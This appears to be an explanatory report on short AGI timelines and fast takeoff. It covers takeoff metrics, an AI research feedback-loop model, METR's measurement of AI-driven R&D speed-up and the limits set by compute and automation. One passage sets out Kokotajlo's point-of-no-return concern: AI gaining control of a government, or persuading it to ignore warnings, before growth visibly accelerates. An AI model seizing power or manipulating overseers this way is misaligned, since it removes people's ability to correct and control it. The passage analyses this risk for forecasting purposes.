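# Short AGI timelines and a fast takeoff: how quickly would economic adaptation be outpaced?

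## What are a short timeline, a fast takeoff and economic adaptation?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work that human experts can do. Forecasters argue about when it will arrive and how soon far more capable AI will follow. The *timeline* is the time from now until AI reaches a stated level of capability, and a short one leaves society little time to prepare. The *takeoff* is the passage from near-human AI to far more capable AI. It is fast if it takes months or a few years, which would give society little time to react.

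Economic adaptation is how firms, workers and governments respond to a new technology. Firms reorganise production, workers change jobs, and governments rewrite laws and pay benefits. They usually had decades to adapt to earlier technologies.

Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people defining it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related terms, ranging from AI that can do most economically valuable work to AI that can carry out its own research and development. The list also includes *transformative AI*, which is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Because this term is defined by AI's effects, AGI could exist for years before it counted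 as transformative.

### Four combinations

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set out timelines and takeoff speeds as a two-by-two matrix in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). Later forecasts fall into all four cells, though some fit their cell more clearly than others.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario of a short timeline with a fast takeoff. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the scenario as one in which AI goes from fully automating computer programming to superintelligence within 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely year at the time of writing, but their median dates were somewhat later.

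Scott Alexander, who co-wrote that scenario, now leans towards a short timeline with a slower takeoff. In the most likely story in his *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), AGI, meaning AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, arrives in 2031. More than half of jobs are automated only by the late 2030s. Around the same time, an AI arrives that could, given its own labs and factories, advance technology by a century in one year. The takeoff therefore lasts six to eight years. But his median gap between AGI and AI plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields is under four years, so if takeoff is measured to that point instead, he is close to those who expect a fast one.

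A longer timeline can also end in a very fast takeoff. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, because he expects that today's language models will never reach it and that an undiscovered, more brain-like design will. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that this design would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent. He reads *AI 2027* as putting the same step at millions of person-years.

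Taken at face value, a 2023 survey of AI researchers falls in the remaining cell, long and slow. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The example is awkward because machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from how the survey worded its two questions. Sarma and colleagues count this gap among the framing effects that make such surveys hard to use.

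Forecasters also disagree about whether a short timeline makes a fast takeoff more or less likely. Altman thought it made one less likely, because an early AGI would arrive before the world had built up a large "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that better software could exploit. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, found the opposite in simulations with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Short timelines tended to come with fast takeoffs, partly because the assumptions that let automation speed up research early also let it do so later. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, is not sure he believes this result, for a reason close to Altman's. If AGI comes late, vast amounts of computing power will already be in place. Since experts disagree even about the direction of the link, a forecast of when AGI will arrive is poor evidence of how fast the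 takeoff will be.

Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster, thinks people overlook this. She writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the dispute over AI risk a decade ago was mostly about whether AGI was near, but now even relative sceptics often expect it within five or ten years. She suspects that many of them expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to change the real world. On that view, AGI is one more innovation that keeps growth in rich countries at about 2% a year, or adds half a percentage point to it. She also notes that people with the shortest timelines often mean a weaker form of AI by "AGI", which makes the takeoff they expect look longer.

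### How to measure a takeoff

The meanings of "fast" and "slow" takeoff have changed considerably. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Most of what people now call a fast takeoff would be moderate by his definition.

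The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more precise test in 2018. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so, so even a "slow" takeoff would be extraordinarily fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple case in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the figures are as follows.

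| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output first doubles within one year between years 4 and 5. It very nearly doubles over the four years before that, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. But someone living through year 2 would see a 7% boom, and three years later the economy would be more than three and a half times the size.

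Output has another weakness as a yardstick, which Kokotajlo raised before he worked on *AI 2027*. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he argued that it could easily come before growth picks up. Accelerating the world economy requires designing new products, testing them and building factories. Gaining control of a government, or just persuading it to ignore warnings, might take much less. He compared this to European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its old path, and growth only became much faster around 1850. The comparison shows that power can shift before output does, but it says little about how likely that is with AI, and Kokotajlo himself warned against relying on it.

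Output still matters for a question about jobs and wages, but the objection applies in a weaker form. A growth rate doesn't show how many people have lost their jobs, or whether a law came in time to help them.

Cotra's alternative is to look at progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She supposes that AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields by 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would then fit into one calendar year. On the classic fast view, physical technology changes little for some months while the AI improves itself, and then centuries of progress happen within months or even days. On her slow view, AI also automates the physical side of its own supply chain, which takes longer but still produces an unrecognisable world within years. Sceptics expect research to go modestly faster,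 or just not to stagnate.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff speed directly by capability, as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The AI only has to be able to do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Assuming AGI came by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance that this would take under three months, 25% under a year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten. When he counted only the tasks of AI research, the chance of it taking under three years fell to 30%. He expected AI to automate AI research earlier than the rest of the economy, so by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would already be speeding up its own development.

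Davidson called these numbers unstable at the time, and they are now out of date, though the measure he used has held up better. With his settings, the underlying model put AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that newer data move the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has systematically replicated the model or stress-tested it.

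The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones that begins inside the AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the arrival of an *automated coder* as the point when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, which makes human researchers obsolete. Next is what the group calls TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is the closest match to AGI as defined above. The group's test is whether it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The last milestone is superintelligence, which is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans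 are above the median professional.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. An economy could pass the first two milestones with hardly any change in employment outside a few firms, which is a reason to distinguish them clearly from effects on workers.

### From a task to a lost job

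The job of a call-centre agent at an electricity supplier consists of *tasks*, or distinct pieces of work: finding the caller's account, explaining a bill, calming someone down, deciding on a refund and writing up the call. *Automation* means a machine or program takes over a task that a person used to do. An AI model may have the capability to explain a bill, but *adoption* begins only when the supplier starts using the model on its phone line.

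Automating half the tasks doesn't necessarily remove half the jobs. The supplier might answer more calls with the same staff, or move its agents onto the difficult disputes. But if it cuts 100 agents to 60, the other 40 experience *displacement*, the loss of a job to automation. (An agent who stays but loses some tasks is displaced in a milder sense.) Of those 40, 25 might find work at hotel desks and hospital reception counters, which is called *reallocation*. Of the remaining 15, ten might still be looking for work and five might have stopped looking.

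*Labour-force participation* is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. All 100 agents counted at the start, and 95 count now. The other five have stopped looking for good, which is called a *labour-force exit*. The unemployment rate also leaves them out, because it counts only people who are searching as unemployed. If the ten searchers also gave up, unemployment among the original 100 would drop to zero with 15 of them out of work. Low unemployment is therefore weak evidence that displaced workers have found new jobs.

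### Four speeds, and what it means to be outpaced

This example involves four speeds. The first is capability, or how fast AI gains abilities, such as going from explaining a bill to settling a dispute. The second is adoption, or how fast suppliers hand those tasks over to AI. The third is how fast displaced agents get back into work. The fourth is how fast institutions respond, for example how soon a benefit reaches the people laid off, a college offers a course they can use, or a regulator decides when a caller must be able to reach a human.

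People confuse these ideas without noticing. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right, because the first is forecasting a capability and the second its consequences. Davidson estimated the two separately. He guessed that AI's abilities would take about three years to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, and that its actual use would take about ten to go from 20% to over 95%, provided the AI did what its makers intended. Similarly, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's median estimate of the gap between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them is ten years, so he mostly expects superhuman AI before human-level AI has finished spreading.

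AI progress and economic adaptation are measured in different units, so "AI is moving faster than the economy" has no definite meaning until both are converted to a common one. For workers, that unit is people per year. Let *D* be the number of workers displaced in a year and *A* the economy's *adjustment capacity*, the largest number of displaced workers it can bring back into work in a year by all routes. The economy is outpaced when *D* stays above *A*. The backlog of displaced people without work then grows by at least *D* − *A* each year. This backlog includes those who have stopped looking for work.

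A country that can reabsorb one million displaced workers a year could cope if AI displaced ten million over twenty years, because that is half a million a year. If the same technology displaced the same number over five years, two million would lose their jobs each year, and five million would still be waiting for work at the end.

Institutions need a separate test because they can fail even when the labour market adapts. They are outpaced when serious harm occurs before they can act on it. For example, if displaced workers spend all their savings in six months and a new benefit takes two years to legislate and pay out, the government is too late, even if they all have jobs by the third year.

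A fast takeoff does not guarantee either failure. If suppliers are slow to change their phone lines, AI can go from human-level to superhuman while *D* barely changes. Either failure can also happen in a slow takeoff. AI that never exceeds human level could still displace people faster than *A* allows if enough employers adopted it at once.

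## Why might the step beyond human-level AI take only months or a few years?

The main argument for a fast takeoff is that AI research is cognitive work, so AI that can do nearly all cognitive work can also do the research that produces better AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion". How fast that would happen depends on how much each improvement speeds up the search for the next one.

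### The feedback loop

Suppose an AI company has a model that is as good at research as its best staff. It uses many copies of the model to look for ways to train and run AI with less computing power. When they find one, the company can run more copies on the chips it already owns, or use the same chips to train a more capable model. The extra copies or the better model can then look for further improvements. If progress keeps accelerating this way without new hardware, it is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

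Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assess the evidence for this loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

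The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, and an automated workforce could be equivalent to millions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the daily total by that number gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to research.

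### When does progress accelerate?

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas run out. A simple equation from the economics of innovation describes how progress depends on both the amount of research labour and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour.

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *E*ᵐ ÷ *S*ⁿ

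Here *c* is a constant. The exponent *m* describes how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *n* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. (Economists usually write these exponents as λ and β.)

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. *E* then grows in proportion to *S*, and the equation becomes

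growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*ᵐ⁻ⁿ

Progress therefore accelerates if *m* is greater than *n*. The ratio *m*/*n* is called the *returns to research effort*, or *r*. If no effort is duplicated, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If *r* = 1.5 and no effort is duplicated, then *m* is 1 and *n* is ⅔. In this example, the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. The next doubling needs about 1.59 times as much research (2 to the power ⅔), but there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes about 21% less time than the one before (1.59 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.79). The table compares this with two lower values of *r*.

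| | *r* = 0.75 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | 2.52 times | 2 times | 1.59 times |
| Length of 1st doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Length of 4th doubling | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Length of 10th doubling | 32 months | 4 months | 15 days |
| Time for all ten | 11.6 years | 3.3 years | 17 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient in every column. With *r* = 1.5, progress is then ten times as fast as it was at the start, so what used to take a year takes about five weeks. With *r* = 0.75, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. With *r* = 1, the pace stays constant and the thousandfold gain arrives in just over three years. If that gain is enough to turn human-level AI into far more capable AI, a fast takeoff doesn't require *r* to exceed 1.

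The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not by how much. If duplicated effort lowers *m* to 0.5 while *r* stays at 1.5, the tenfold speed-up takes twenty doublings over 33 months.

### How good is the evidence on r?

Chan and colleagues reach almost the same answer as the worked example, using measured values. They rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Averaging across the subfields gives *m* = 1.40 and *n* = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

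The value of *m* is odd. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6, whereas duplicated effort should make the pace less than double. If *m* were capped at 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take longer, about 23 months. That is still fast, but the date depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well.

Ho and Whitfill used historical data on how efficiently researchers could train AI in each subfield, and measured research labour by counting the different authors who had published in it. This could bias *r* in either direction, since the count may miss people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. The 90% intervals for *r* in the three subfields are 0.38 to 2.71, 0.73 to 2.09 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies wholly above 1, so the data are compatible with progress that fades.

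The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing very quickly, which probably makes *r* look too high. Some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when computing power is plentiful but fairly small ones otherwise. This is a problem for the argument because a software intelligence explosion is supposed to happen while the stock of chips stays roughly the same.

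Other omissions probably make *r* look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements after a model's initial training, such as better fine-tuning and tool use. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could. Finally, economists have tested this kind of equation on growth of a few per cent a year, but these estimates apply it to growth many times faster.

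Even if *r* is above 1, something the equation ignores could slow the loop. The most discussed possibility is limited computing power for experiments. Training data could also run short, since Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028. But models increasingly learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. In biology, the answer may have to come from a slow laboratory experiment.

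Some research tasks may be impossible to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson, Halperin and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes this problem. But Chan and colleagues know of no data showing which tasks will remain difficult or how much those tasks would slow the rest. Large training runs could also slow progress, since they can take three months or more regardless of the number of AI researchers.

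### How steep could the curve become?

Each doubling in the worked example takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. Researchers who use such equations expect them to stop matching reality before efficiency becomes infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines where that point might be and finds that the time needed to go round the loop is crucial.

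The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to design, train and deploy a successor before that successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of each round the *generation time*. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the curve never becomes vertical, no matter how large the gain per round.

Ord proves that the curve goes to infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. If successive generations take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they all fit into one year, and even a constant gain per generation is enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so the curve can't reach infinity at a finite date, however much each generation improves.

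Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under earlier models, this would be the start of an infinite spike, but Ord shows that the curve could equally keep getting steeper without ever becoming vertical. He finds it plausible that a takeoff would pass through several phases. At first, automation would shorten the rounds of improvement and the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds reached their minimum length, growth would settle into a new, much faster exponential. The curve would eventually flatten as the possible improvements ran out.

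In the worked example, the tenth doubling takes 15 days. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, each generation would have to be 64 times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace. Improvements to the software around an existing model can come much sooner, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project corrected their forecasting model on a similar point in August 2026. It now simulates the training needed to apply a software improvement, which lowers the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

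A takeoff could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, a decade of progress would take a year. He also doubts that measurements can show in advance which kind of growth is under way, because tiny differences near the thresholds lead to very different outcomes and the available measures of AI capability are noisy.

### What can AI already do?

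METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Chan and colleagues report that the time horizon first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete tasks that take people several months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, and gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier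 plot.

However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the performance of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it climbs fairly steadily with each multiple of task length. This gives more reason to doubt the early part of METR's trend than the later growth.

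A bigger worry is that checkable tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing which question to study. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. Ord argues that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test.

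*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon implied by benchmark scores was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. By itself, such a gap might mean little more than a delay, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 20 months if each doubling takes four. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, benchmark trends will be a poor guide to when AI can run a research project.

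### Has AI research already sped up?

Anthropic publishes some of the most direct figures on how much of its research AI does. Chan and colleagues cite its report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. They also cite its estimate that AI did 26% of its research and development in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The 26% estimate is more relevant to the feedback loop because writing code is only part of research, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

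Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues on METR's website that this implies coding agents alone give an individual researcher a gain of somewhat over two times. Employees' impressions are an uncertain guide too. In a trial with open-source developers in early 2025, METR (2026) found that using AI made tasks take 19% longer. In a later trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most may have been missing from the trial.

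The most important evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

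Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind this conclusion. They come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score.

| METR's estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
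| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

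Another reason for caution is that the public models alone could be showing a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, rather than a lasting change of pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The steady acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included. AI progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR itself thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

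On the other hand, METR had little reason to exaggerate. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Mowshowitz adds that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

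Anthropic's estimate was also close to two. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

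*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would require much more than double the research labour. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.) AI capabilities improve through more computing power as well as better software, so if software accounts for the whole speed-up, it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software research needs labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power doesn't grow any faster, labour must increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

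This calculation makes present AI look very powerful, but it also shows why more AI labour might not speed up progress proportionally. On Cotra's assumptions, ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress.

There is less evidence from other companies. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google as saying it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation. Neither statement indicates how much faster the research has become, so METR's estimate for one company may not hold for the others.

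### How did the AI Futures Project get to 2027?

METR's assessment was the biggest single influence on the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. The group took it to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the group's own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive of the three forecasters'.

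Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing productivity gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
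| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-times speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

If the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, they show slower growth and the February date moves later. After weighing all this, the forecasters gave chances of 35% to 65% that TED-AI, their closest equivalent to AGI, will arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

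The methods are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of them depend on data from Anthropic, and several extend a trend that has lasted only months. Self-reports may also overstate productivity. If the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, there is much less reason to move the forecasts earlier. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

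The August forecast started instead from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-times speed-up. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, which leads to May 2028. After combining this with other methods, his median for the automated coder was November 2027. Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. Three months later, all of them expected the more advanced superhuman researcher in 2027.

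The group had previously pushed its forecasts well past the dates in *AI 2027*. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and he expected superintelligence about one year after that. Lifland's median was in the early 2030s, and he expected the step to superintelligence to take about two years.

The scenario has a mixed record. When Lifland and Kokotajlo scored its predictions for 2025, progress on quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%, and in August the group put it at 70% to 90%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's contribution to research speed was behind schedule, partly because the group had lowered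 its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By November 2026, the group considered this contribution five months ahead of the scenario, based mainly on METR's assessment of one company.

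## What could stretch that step over many years?

METR's staff saw no obvious bottleneck that would keep Anthropic's research from speeding up further over the next year. But a full takeoff requires much more than a year of faster research. Making AI software a thousand times as efficient takes ten doublings, and an obstacle that hardly matters for the first two could be the main constraint by the fifth. Some obstacles would only delay the step to far more capable AI, while others could halt it until the world has built many more chips.

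### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips. In a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers multiply while the stock of chips stays fixed, so each researcher has less and less computing power for experiments. Better researchers can partly make up for this by discarding bad ideas early, designing smaller tests and learning more from each result. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as computing power.

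Economists usually model this with the following formula, in which *L* is labour and *K* is computing power for experiments, both relative to their starting levels, and σ is the elasticity. The two inputs have equal weight here.

research effort = (½*K*ᵖ + ½*L*ᵖ)^(1/*p*), where *p* = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how many times research effort grows if labour increases and computing power doesn't.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
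|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 |

Below 1, research effort has a ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double it. (Cotra's estimate that labour has to grow by the square of the software speed-up corresponds to an elasticity of 1.)

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies can easily replace one with the other, they should have responded by using much more computing power per employee, and they did. In the baseline model, each 1% rise in wages relative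 to the price of computing power went with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee. This elasticity of 2.58 would be more than high enough to allow an explosion.

Their alternative model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that useful experiments have to be close in scale to the best current models, so they need more computing power as those models grow. Although each unit of computing power became cheaper, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if researchers couldn't replace them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

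If researchers can't substitute for experiments at all, a million extra AI researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too. An explosion could then happen only if ideas became so much easier to find as the software improved that a constant number of human researchers could set it off. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they spend on research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they spend on training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the main variable in the alternative model. The baseline result is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just below the threshold, with a different way of calculating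 the price of computing power.

It therefore matters whether small experiments can reveal what will work in a large model. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a study that retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. The study could explain a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. A company that had tested those changes only on small models could have badly underestimated their benefit.

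AI might also get better at extrapolating from small tests to full scale. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the resources needed for one full-scale test. But a fixed level of skill gives only a one-off gain, so the skill would have to keep improving as the number of AI researchers grew.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

If people still have to do some of the research, they could hold up the rest. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, models research as a large set of complementary tasks. In his model, *capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency.

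Human researchers do the remaining tasks, which limits how much AI can contribute. If α is the share that AI can do and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research capacity by at most

1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is about sixfold when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If tasks couldn't replace each other at all, the limits would be twofold and tenfold.

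An explosion therefore requires the human share to keep shrinking. It also requires efficiency to keep rising, because otherwise AI that learns new tasks only spreads the same computing power more thinly. Tadepalli derives one condition for each:

- **Efficiency:** growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labour > 1
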